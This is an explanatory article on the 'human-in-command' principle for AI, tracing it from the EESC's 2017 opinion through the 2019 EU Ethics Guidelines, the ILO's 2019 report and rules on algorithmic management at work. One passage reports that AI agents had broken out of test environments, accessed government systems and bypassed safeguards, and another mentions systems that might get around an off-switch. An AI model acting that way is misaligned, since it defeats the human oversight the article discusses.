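# The human-in-command principle for AI

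## The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion of 2017

The human-in-command principle holds that people should decide whether, when and how to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and should be able to withdraw it later. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, recommended this approach in a 2017 opinion. An expert group advising the European Commission and a commission of the International Labour Organization both used the phrase in 2019. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a narrower form of human control over some systems.

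Supervising a system is a different job from deciding whether and how to use it. A supervisor watches software that is already running and steps in when something goes wrong. Most of what regulators call human oversight is this kind of work, whether a person can intervene in every decision cycle (human-in-the-loop) or can intervene during design and then monitors the running system (human-on-the-loop). The human-in-command principle covers the earlier decisions to buy the software, set it a task and give its output weight.

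DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American nonprofit, illustrates the difference with an invented case. A clerk in a housing office oversees a tool that ranks applicants. Each morning she gets two hundred names, each with a one-line reason, and has forty minutes to check them, or twelve seconds a name. She can move anyone up or down, but she can't see what the ranking left out. Another hour and fuller reasons would make her a better supervisor, but they have no bearing on whether the office should rank people by software at all, and she can't decide that by moving names.

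### An opinion that binds nobody

The Committee is made up of representatives of employers, workers and other civil society organisations from across the EU. It has no vote on legislation. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council consult it, and it can also issue an "own-initiative opinion" without being asked. The institutions are free to ignore its opinions. At best, an own-initiative opinion gives the officials who draft the laws wording and proposals to consider, and evidence that employers and unions could agree on them.

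The EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), file number INT/806, was an opinion of this kind. The Committee decided to write it on 22 September 2016, and Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from its Workers' Group, was chosen to draft it. The plenary, which included employers, adopted the text on 31 May 2017 with 159 votes in favour, only 3 against and 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition in the EU's Official Journal, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

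A year later, Muller said that the Commission had taken her suggestions "almost 100% into account", according to *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018), a report for the news service Agence Europe. As rapporteur, Muller isn't the best judge of her own influence, but Solal also describes her text as a basis for the AI strategy that the Commission published on 25 April 2018.

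The phrase "human in command" has lasted better than the consensus behind it. When the Committee later wrote an opinion on AI at work, its Employers' Group lodged a counter-opinion. This lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, but had enough support for the Committee to append it to the opinion. According to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*, the employers wanted the EU to work within its existing laws and enforce them fully, so that companies follow the "human in command" principle. Both sides could therefore endorse the principle while disagreeing about whether it called for new legislation, and it seems easy to endorse as long as nobody specifies who commands what.

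### If, when and how

The opinion calls for responsible, safe and useful development of AI in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". It states this principle twice, in paragraph 1.6 among the recommendations and in paragraph 3.42 at the end of the analysis. The English wording used here comes from a position paper that the EESC published in January 2019.

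In the Committee's press release, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller said that people's command should extend to "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". This ruled out a narrow reading of the formula that the plenary adopted, which alone could mean little more than supervising machines and being able to stop them. Her examples were whether we want AI to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions, and whether we accept AI that may endanger our safety, privacy or autonomy. Her explanation contains most of what later readers took from the principle, but it is the rapporteur's own, and the words "if, when and how" don't appear in the adopted formula.

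Parts of the opinion support her. Paragraph 3.12 calls for determining which decisions people may leave to AI and which they may not, and when human intervention should be desirable or compulsory. The surrounding text mentions policing, mortgage applications and admission to insurance as areas where automated decisions already affected people's lives. The Committee also supported the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations for a ban on autonomous weapon systems, and wanted the planned United Nations talks to cover cyberwarfare too. A ban is a clear case of deciding "if", since it leaves no system to supervise.

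Under paragraph 3.8, a system may go into use only if it meets specific requirements for internal and external safety. Internal safety means that the system is well programmed, resists hacking and keeps working. External safety means that it behaves safely in society, including in unfamiliar or critical situations and after it has learned further in use. Policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society organisations should set these requirements together.

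Paragraph 3.12 has no such list. It states that somebody must settle which decisions to leave to machines, but not who. Muller's "we" doesn't specify this either. Parliament, a hospital board, a patient and a software buyer could each claim to be the human who decides whether AI takes part in a diagnosis. They could easily disagree, and the opinion offers no way to choose between them.

In the June 2018 remarks that Solal reported, Muller sketched a rule for dividing decisions between humans and machines. Where the risk is high, a human should decide, possibly with a machine's help. Elsewhere the machine may decide, so long as a human can explain its reasons, and she called this requirement being "in command". Within a year, Muller had thus given the phrase she had promoted a much narrower meaning than "if, when and how". A bank employee who can explain why the software refused a loan may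 have had no say in whether the software should be refusing loans. By 2025 the phrase was also used for one of several oversight techniques. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) discuss human-in-command alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as models of oversight.

### Command at work

On jobs, the opinion observes that algorithms already determined and distributed work without human intervention, and that AI gave employers more ways to monitor their staff. It insists that governments and the social partners (the organisations of employers and of workers that negotiate with each other) can determine how AI develops and enters the workplace, and that they should use that power to the full. It says they should ask what people are good at, such as creativity, empathy and cooperation, and which tasks we want people to keep doing.

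The phrase "human-in-command" appears here twice more, in the narrower sense of an individual employee's control over their own work. According to paragraph 3.25, developers should involve workers in building systems that complement human labour, so that the systems are useful and workers keep enough autonomy, control, satisfaction and pleasure in their jobs. In paragraph 3.27, the Committee calls for education in working with AI from an early age, for the same reason.

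Co-design of this kind gives workers a voice in how a system operates, but not obviously in whether it is introduced, because they join a project that already exists. A warehouse worker might help design a picking assistant and like using it, yet never have had the chance to say that the warehouse was better off without it. The opinion assigns the choice of whether to introduce a system to governments and social partners, but it offers no way to resolve the ordinary case in which the employer wants the system and the union doesn't. The Committee returned to the subject in March 2026, when it adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and evaluate workers (EESC, 2026).

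Two other remarks in the EESC opinion bear on how much command was available in practice. The first is that AI may impoverish jobs and cause people to lose important abilities. The opinion treats this as a problem of job quality, but it also makes a system harder to withdraw later, because staff who have forgotten how to do the work by hand can't easily stop using the software. The second is that five American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) controlled most AI development, along with the data and expertise behind it. European governments and social partners could decide what to let into a workplace but had much less influence over what those companies built. The opinion proposed a European infrastructure of open-source learning environments, test sites and high-quality data, partly to widen access. It also noted, without endorsing, proposals for workers and employers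 to share ownership of AI systems.

### Why a robot should not be a legal person

The Committee never explains the phrase "machines remain machines" in its opinion, but applies it most clearly in the passage on liability. Earlier in 2017 the European Parliament had proposed exploring an "electronic personality" for robots. A legal person, such as a company, can hold property, owe debts and be sued. A robot with that status could itself owe compensation for damage it caused. The Committee opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI systems.

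Liability law compensates victims, but it also makes manufacturers careful, because they expect to pay for the harm their products do. The EESC argues that manufacturers would lose this incentive if the robot were liable instead. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. In the EESC position paper's words, legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law". The EESC adds that people could abuse the new status. It gives no example, but one can imagine a firm running its most dangerous business through a robot that has no money to pay damages.

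Supporters of electronic personality could reply that the law already does this for companies, whose owners aren't normally liable for the company's debts. The Committee rejects the comparison because a natural person always bears the ultimate liability behind a company. This is the weakest step in the argument. Limited liability exists so that shareholders lose no more than they invested, and a bankrupt company can leave its victims with no one to sue who is able to pay. Conceding this may still help the Committee's case more than it harms it, because if the company form already lets people shed some of the risk they create, a further legal form with no people in it would presumably let them shed more.

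Others objected to the proposal's description of robots. RENFORCE Blog (2018), from Utrecht University, questioned whether a robot could be free of external control when somebody had to build it. It also pointed out that even the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, could count as "taking decisions". The blog cited Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning's view that one could still trace the human involvement in a robot's actions.

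The words "at present" are an important qualification. The difficult case, which the Committee singles out, is a system that keeps learning after its release and then does something its maker didn't foresee. Refusing to make the system a legal person doesn't settle who should pay. The Committee acknowledges this and asks for a study of whether existing rules on product liability, strict liability and fault are adequate. But the refusal does keep liability with people and the organisations they run, which gives those who expect to pay a reason to ask whether the system should be running at all.

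### "At all times"

The opinion's analysis ends with superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. The EESC cites Stephen Hawking's warning that general AI would mean the end of humanity because it would then develop faster than people could follow. It says some experts therefore want a kill switch or reset button for systems that run out of control. The Parliament's legal affairs committee had backed a kill switch for robots that January. The EESC mentions the idea without adopting it, repeats the human-in-command formula, and complains that talk of superintelligence was overshadowing the debate about AI already in use.

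An off-switch, which the AI Act later included in its rules for high-risk systems, covers only one part of the human-in-command principle. It lets people shut down a running system if they notice the trouble in time and the system can't get around the switch, but it doesn't help them decide whether to start using the system.

The more demanding words are "at all times", and the language versions differ slightly on what must hold at all times. In the Committee's English, people "retain control". In the final Polish text, they are *able* to retain it, in both places where the formula appears. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch version that the Committee's single-market section approved on 4 May 2017, uses both wordings: people will keep control in the recommendations, and will be able to keep it in the passage on superintelligence. The difference may only reflect translators'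 habits, but the weaker wording is better, because nobody actively controls every machine at every moment. An engineer can at least try to test whether people could take control if they wanted to.

On either wording, the formula sets a condition for using AI but doesn't show that anyone can meet it. The opinion gives a reason for doubt when it describes neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, as often being black boxes that even their makers increasingly could not understand. The principle implies that people shouldn't use a system they can't keep under control, though the Committee never quite says so. It comes closest in the safety requirements of paragraph 3.8 and in its request that policymakers, industry, social partners and academics watch together for "game-changers", such as sudden leaps in AI's abilities, dangerous situations and system failures, so that they can act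 in time.

By 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A safety requirement that takes effect when a product goes into use cannot prevent an escape during testing.

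The Commission's own advisers later applied the condition to the development of AI as well as its deployment. On 16 November 2026 its European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that the pace of development and deployment should match the danger. It says lower-risk applications may advance more quickly, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Safety and security are to be "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". Like the 2017 opinion, the statement is advice, which the Commission may decline. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently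 of the companies that make them. Without that ability, a government that wanted to refuse a system would have to rely largely on its maker's account of it.

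## The three kinds of human oversight in the 2019 Ethics Guidelines

On 9 March 2018 the European Commission announced that it would set up an expert group on AI, and the EESC welcomed this as its own success. In a statement carried in EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*, the Committee said that the announcement "fully took on board" the requests in the 2017 opinion. It listed a European code of ethics for AI, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws suited AI, and more innovation, especially for the common good, but it did not list human command.

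The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met in June 2018. Its 52 members were to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The guidelines would supply the code that the Committee wanted, and the recommendations could deal with law and innovation. The members included Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the 2017 opinion, and people from Google, IBM and Airbus, as well as trade unionists, consumer advocates, lawyers and philosophers. The Committee was probably only one of several influences on the Group's creation. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the Group's coordinator (Smuha, 2019), places its creation in the context of the Commission's AI strategy, which followed an invitation from the heads of government in the European Council.

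The Group's rules required it to seek consensus, so no faction could outvote another. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. None did, although according to a note on the first page, not all of them agree with every statement. A text that had to satisfy so many rival interests was likely to leave awkward questions open, and the Guidelines did not settle who is in command.

### The draft of December 2018

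The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, lists human oversight as one of ten requirements, under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". The draft does not use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command. It calls for more testing and stricter governance of more autonomous systems, and for more or earlier human intervention where a system affects society more. A footnote grades autonomy on five levels, from software that only reacts to a stimulus to a machine that has to understand the rules and conventions around it. The section's one concrete provision for users is that they, particularly at work, may deviate from what the system has chosen or recommended.

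The draft's checklist also includes questions for developers and deployers about whether they have planned a "stop button", whether people can take control at each stage, and who in the organisation verifies that AI stays under human responsibility.

The chapter on ethical principles gives something closer to command to the people affected by AI. Consumers and users should have a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know when they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. A footnote adds a right for people at work to decide, "individually and collectively", how AI operates there. This is stronger than the co-design that the Committee recommended in 2017, but neither covers whether the employer introduces the system.

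More than 500 people commented on the draft during a six-week consultation. The Group met four more times and, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), delivered a revised text to the Commission in March. It published the text on 8 April 2019. The revised version had seven requirements instead of ten, and the three terms now appeared under the first, "human agency and oversight". Muller may well have brought in "human-in-command", since she had promoted the phrase for two years, but it could also have come from another member or from the consultation. The Group's fiercest argument was about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Smuha reports that members debated these risks until the last hour of their last meeting.

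### Three definitions

The final wording names three ways people may achieve oversight. Pratesi and Siebert reproduce it in the online guide *Human Agency and Oversight*.

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The Group concedes that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". It can be impossible because some systems work too quickly for human oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injector pumps. Even where there is time, intervention can be undesirable, as with a spam filter, because few people would want a stranger to read every message it blocks.

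Human-on-the-loop (HOTL) means the capability for "human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with "monitoring the system's operation".

The Group defines human-in-command (HIC) as the ability "to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider effects on the economy, society, law and ethics, and to "decide when and how to use the system" in a given situation. Such a decision can involve not using AI in that situation, setting how much discretion people keep while they use it, or ensuring that somebody can override the system's decisions.

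HIC therefore adds the option of not using the system at all. It also adds attention to effects that nobody could find by inspecting individual decisions. For example, a hiring tool might rank each applicant exactly as the employer wished, but if every large employer in a region used the same tool, the same people would be turned down everywhere.

Still, this version of the principle is narrower than Muller's "if, when and how". The Group kept "when and how" but turned "if" into an example, tied to a particular situation. A hospital could read the definition as permission to ignore its diagnostic software for an unusual patient, without ever asking whether it should have bought the software. The half of the definition about broader impact is relevant to that question, but it covers only overseeing the impact, not acting on it.

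The Group also changed the principle's rank. Command came before supervision in Muller's explanation, but in the guidelines it is one of three kinds of oversight joined by "or". An organisation could choose to monitor its system and regard command as the option it didn't take. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents the document, lists the same three approaches with "and". This makes better sense because somebody always decides to use a system, even if only by approving its purchase, so an organisation can exercise command carelessly but can't really opt out of it.

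Other passages in the guidelines give the person in command some grounds for refusing to use a system. If a system may harm fundamental rights, the organisation should assess the impact before development begins, including whether the risks can be reduced or justified as necessary in a democratic society. The guidelines come closest to saying when a system should not be used in a section on trade-offs, which the Group added after the consultation. As Smuha quotes it, if nobody can find an ethically acceptable trade-off, the system's development, deployment and use "should not proceed in that form".

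The oversight paragraph ends with the rule that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The draft had tied this duty to the system's autonomy. The new wording is an improvement because it covers software that only makes recommendations, but makes them faster than staff can read them. The draft's rule could miss such software because it has little autonomy. Neither version specifies how much extra testing makes up for a given loss of oversight.

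### Ten thousand job applications

An example with illustrative numbers shows what each approach would require. An employer receives 10,000 applications and uses AI to rank them.

To apply HITL in earnest, a recruiter might read each of the 10,000 files for three minutes before accepting or changing its place in the ranking. That would take 500 hours, which is more than twelve working weeks for one person. The definition, however, requires only the *capability* to intervene in each decision, so an employer could claim to meet it with a screen on which the recruiter may open any file but usually clicks "approve all".

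Alternatively, the recruiter checks a random 5% of the files. Five hundred files at three minutes each take 25 hours. This is the monitoring part of HOTL. The employer would also have to work on the design, for example by deciding beforehand that the tool must not mark people down for a gap in employment. Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the tool wrongly rejects 200 strong applicants, about ten of them will be in the sample, enough for an attentive recruiter to see that something is wrong. If it wrongly rejects 20, the sample will contain one on average, and there is a 36% chance that it contains none (0.95 to the power of 20). The check helps rejected applicants outside the sample only if somebody acts on what it reveals.

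The HIC questions are who decided to use the tool, for which posts, and what finding would end its use. The recruiter could spend either 500 hours or 25 on reading without answering them. These questions take little time to ask, and the answers determine how much reading the recruiter has to do.

The employer can combine all three approaches. For example, 9,000 of the applications might be for warehouse jobs and 1,000 for childcare jobs. The head of personnel decides not to use AI to rank the childcare applicants, so recruiters read those files themselves, which takes 50 hours. For the warehouse jobs, they check a 5% sample of 450 files in 22.5 hours. They also read in full any file that the tool flags as uncertain, which puts a person in the loop for those cases. The head of personnel also decides in advance that the employer will stop using the tool if more than 2% of the sampled applicants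 have been wrongly rejected.

Withdrawing the tool would also leave recruiters with 8,550 unread warehouse applications, or 427.5 hours of work. An employer that hasn't planned for those hours, or for a later starting date, will be tempted to decide that the error rate was acceptable after all. So the power to withdraw a system depends partly on having spare staff and time, which the Group's definition doesn't mention.

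### Overlaps and gaps

The definitions overlap. HIC includes ensuring that people can override a decision, and overriding single decisions sounds like the work of a human in the loop. The wording partly separates the two, because the person in command has to *ensure* the ability to override, and somebody else may use it. For example, a head of personnel exercises command by telling recruiters that they may restore a rejected applicant, while a recruiter who restores one is intervening in a decision. This still leaves a loophole, because a company could point to its override button as proof of human command when nobody had ever considered whether to use the system.

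A more serious gap is that the Group never specifies which humans command. Smuha notes that the guidelines address "AI practitioners", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI other than as end-users or consumers. On that reading, the employer commands a hiring tool, as it already did. The guidelines also require that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate, so the employer isn't the only overseer. But the definition of human-in-command gives no role to the applicants, or to the recruiters whose work the tool changes. The draft's footnote on collective decisions at work had at least mentioned people other than management.

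Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, attacks the whole approach in *Human Control over Automation* (2020), arguing that the EU's policy documents ignore decades of research on how badly people control automated systems. She traces the idea of human control to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for American aviation. Fitts credited humans with better judgment and improvisation, and machines with more speed and computing power. In her view, policymakers still divide the work this way and overlook the later criticism. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people to watch the machine and step in when it fails, which they do poorly. They get bored, stop noticing alarms that go off too often, and rely too much on the machine's output, a tendency called automation bias.

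Koulu adds that a human overseer can end up as a scapegoat. She draws on Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Both were blamed on human error, although the system's design and the way people and machines interacted had contributed.

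The Group had recognised part of the problem, since it conceded that constant intervention often isn't possible and asked for more testing where oversight is weak. The criticism applies less directly to HIC, because most of the research Koulu cites concerns people watching machines rather than people deciding in a meeting whether to buy a hiring tool. But the people in the meeting depend on those who watch. If the recruiter who checks the sample tends to agree with the ranking, the head of personnel will receive a reassuring report and keep a bad tool. HIC could help with assigning blame, since it directs attention to whoever chose the system, provided that the organisation has recorded who that was.

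Koulu also considers the possibility that human control serves some purpose other than effective supervision, such as making decisions legitimate. This would be a better defence of human command than of human monitoring, because one can believe that people are entitled to decide whether software ranks job applicants without believing that they are good at catching its mistakes. But this defence would give no assurance of safety.

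Manheim and Homewood object to the Group's vocabulary. They use "control" for operational measures that people take to prevent failures, before or while a system runs. They use "oversight" for what happens afterwards, such as reviews, appeals and liability, and for policy and governance decisions. By these definitions, the Group used "oversight" for both activities. HITL is mostly control, HOTL is a mix of the two, and HIC is mostly oversight, apart from the power to override.

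Their distinction is useful because it shows why timing matters. If the employer holds back all rejection letters until the recruiter has checked the sample, the check can prevent harm and counts as control. If the letters have already gone out, the same 25 hours of work are oversight, and the employer can at most apologise and reconsider. Manheim and Homewood also argue that oversight meant to prevent failures depends on control. A head of personnel who orders the tool stopped, for example, needs someone who can stop it in time. They want organisations to ask whether meaningful supervision is possible at all in a given setting. The person in command should probably settle this question first, because a "no" would be a strong reason not to use the system.

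### The Committee's response

On 30 October 2019, the EESC gave its opinion on the Commission's communication about the guidelines, by 198 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. Franca Salis-Madinier was the rapporteur this time. The main text of the opinion, *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), supports human oversight and recalls that the Committee had called for it before, but it doesn't use the phrase "human-in-command". It says that people must remain free to decide differently from the AI system. That is close to what the 2018 draft had offered users, but much less than the power to decide whether to have the system.

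The Committee went further on work. It wanted employers to inform and consult workers and their representatives when introducing AI that is likely to change how they organise, supervise, evaluate or recruit staff. This gives workers a chance to object to the system itself, although the employer may still go ahead. The Committee also wanted workers to learn how to stop machines in an emergency.

It was pleased that the Commission had adopted some of its principles, but disappointed that no specific measures on consumer rights, security or liability had followed. It also doubted that oversight would be enough to establish responsibility or build trust, and asked for clear rules assigning responsibility for violations to natural persons or legal entities. This request continued its 2017 argument against making robots legal persons. Such rules would also fill part of the gap in the Group's definition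 by specifying who is responsible for a system.

The European Economic and Social Committee proposed a European certificate, based partly on the Group's checklist, for companies that followed the rules. Organisations were then piloting the checklist, which they did until 1 December 2019, and the Group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It includes 19 questions on human agency and oversight, but it is a self-assessment, so the organisation that chose the system also judges the answers. Binding duties on oversight came only with the AI Act.

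## The ILO commission's 2019 report and the rules on algorithms at work

The 2017 opinion left governments and the social partners to decide whether AI should enter the workplace, but gave them no way to settle the question when an employer and a union disagree. Employers and unions usually settle such disagreements through collective bargaining. In January 2019 a commission of the International Labour Organization (ILO) recommended both human command over AI and bargaining over how people work with technology.

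The ILO is the United Nations agency for labour. Delegates of governments, employers and workers vote to adopt its conventions, which are treaties that bind the countries that ratify them. For its centenary in 2019, the ILO appointed an independent Global Commission on the Future of Work with 27 members. Its co-chairs, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Prime Minister Stefan Löfven of Sweden, both had trade union backgrounds. The commission met four times, and its report, the ILO's *Work for a brighter future* (2019), came out on 22 January. The report is not binding, and the co-chairs warn in the preface that members may not agree with every proposal.

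### Final decisions and negotiated jobs

The report recommends a human-in-command approach that ensures "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms". It also recommends that workers and managers negotiate the design of work.

The Global Commission reasons that machines can take over dirty and dangerous tasks, and that robots working beside people can reduce stress and injuries. But automation can also leave workers with less control and duller jobs that need less skill. The outcome depends on how people design the work, so the commission wants workers to have a say in it. In the summary it calls this negotiating, but in the main text it mentions only detailed "job crafting" discussions between workers and management, which can leave management's plans unchanged.

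Sensors and wearable devices also let employers watch staff far more closely than a foreman could. The report calls for regulation of such surveillance, and of algorithmic management generally, to protect workers' dignity. Employers should tell workers about any monitoring and face limits on collecting data that could lead to discrimination, such as union membership. Workers should be able to see their own data and pass it to their representatives or a regulator. Sharing data with representatives helps in bargaining, because a union can't negotiate sensibly about a system without knowing what the system records.

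This version of the principle covers fewer subjects than the 2017 opinion, which also dealt with weapons, insurance and policing, but it has a wider reach, since the ILO's members include nearly every country. The word "final" makes it weaker than Muller's "if, when and how", because it allows software to do everything up to the last step and doesn't require anyone to decide first whether to use the software.

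Suppose a warehouse uses software to set each worker a target of 120 items an hour and to draft a warning for anyone who misses it three times. If a supervisor reads and signs each warning, a human has made the final decision. But the supervisor may never review the target, which determines how hard everyone works all day. Negotiation over the design of work could cover the target, so the Global Commission's two recommendations are much more effective together.

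A case from Italy shows the same problem. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Riders who missed work got less access to shifts afterwards, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rule that only humans may dismiss people would not have helped them, because nobody had dismissed them. A union negotiating the shift system would probably have asked how it treated strikes.

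### From "command" to "control"

The phrase probably reached the ILO through the unions. In December 2017, seven months after the EESC's opinion, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published ten principles for ethical AI. The fourth is to adopt a human-in-command approach, and its text closely follows the Committee's formula, including the words "at all times". Two other principles, which oppose an AI arms race and giving robots legal responsibility, also resemble positions in the opinion. Philip Jennings, who led UNI at the time, was a member of the Global Commission. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the ILO's staff could have found the phrase in the Committee's opinion themselves.

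In June 2019 governments, employers and workers adopted the ILO's Centenary Declaration, which calls for a "human-centred approach to the future of work" and for using technology to achieve decent work. The declaration omits the human-in-command principle. "Human-centred" is easier for everyone to accept, partly because it doesn't require anyone to make a particular decision.

In June 2020 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the main European employers' organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. Its chapter on AI uses the phrase "human in control" instead of "human in command". The signatories left their national members to carry out the agreement within three years, so it never became an EU law, and its effect depended on what employers and unions did in each country.

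Taken literally, "control" is a retreat from "command", because it assumes the machine is already in place. But the 2020 agreement also describes how management and workers' representatives examine a new technology together and plan its introduction, so it keeps part of the older idea. The unions do not seem to regard the new wording as a defeat. In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, ETUC itself asked for a directive to regulate workplace AI on the "human-in-control" principle.

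The EESC has now adopted the newer phrase too. Its March 2026 opinion, *Enhancing quality in employment and working conditions*, says that AI and algorithmic management can improve jobs if they respect the human-in-control principle. The EESC is fairly optimistic about safety, training and work-life balance, but warns of more intense work, stress and less freedom to make decisions. It wants employers to address these risks by involving the social partners and through collective bargaining.

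### Uber's risk team in Kraków

Applying either phrase requires a way to tell whether a human really made a decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide this on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask how it had reached these decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that a team of employees then made the decision. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), it did so because under Dutch procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it,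 and the drivers had not contested Uber's.

On appeal, Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation.

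Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires review to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the Amsterdam ruling, the company must also be able to prove that this happened. The most telling evidence would probably be how often reviewers disagree with the software. A team that has confirmed all of 1,000 fraud alerts may have been careful, but the company would need more than its own word to prove it.

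The drivers had mainly asked for information. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three rulings, reports that the court largely granted their requests. In the case against Ola, these covered, among other things, a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated journeys. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply in full, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

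On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a much larger penalty, a fine of about €825 million against Uber, for automatically suspending and closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

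None of this settled whether Uber should use fraud-detection software. The company could satisfy the Amsterdam court by keeping the same software and giving the Kraków team more time, more authority and a telephone. In another case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. A reviewer could hardly examine each ride before the passenger gave up waiting. If the foundation wins, Uber may therefore have to reconsider its use of the software, which is a question of command.

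### Rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer than the GDPR to the Global Commission's formula. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Simet and Bacciarelli put their number in the EU at about 43 million. Only a human may suspend or dismiss these workers. They also have a right to learn how automated systems judge their performance and to have a person review significant decisions.

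There is some reason to think this would prevent mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The company later cleared nearly half of those workers. That would mean roughly one respondent in seven lost access to work and was then cleared of wrongdoing, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

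Article 10 of the directive also addresses the weakness of the Kraków team. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, which can include ceasing to use the system. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Workers are still not in command, because the platform decides after the consultation, but the directive makes withdrawal a legal possibility that somebody has to consider.

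EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for adopting these laws was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli could name only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted them. Eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but this is slow and does little in the meantime for a courier who has suddenly lost their account.

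The ILO has also made rules for platforms. The Global Commission had recommended an international system of minimum rights for platform workers, modelled partly on the ILO's convention for seafarers, who also work across many jurisdictions. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by the law firm Littler, reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with the United States among those against. The convention covers both employees and the self-employed but binds only countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes.

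The convention's rules on algorithms don't go as far as the 2019 report. Workers seriously harmed by an automated decision may ask for a written explanation. For matters such as non-payment, suspension or termination, they may also ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement", according to *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog. The Global Commission wanted a person to make the final decision, but the convention apparently lets a machine make it and involves a person when the worker complains. Workers who don't know about the procedure, or can't wait for it, therefore get no human decision.

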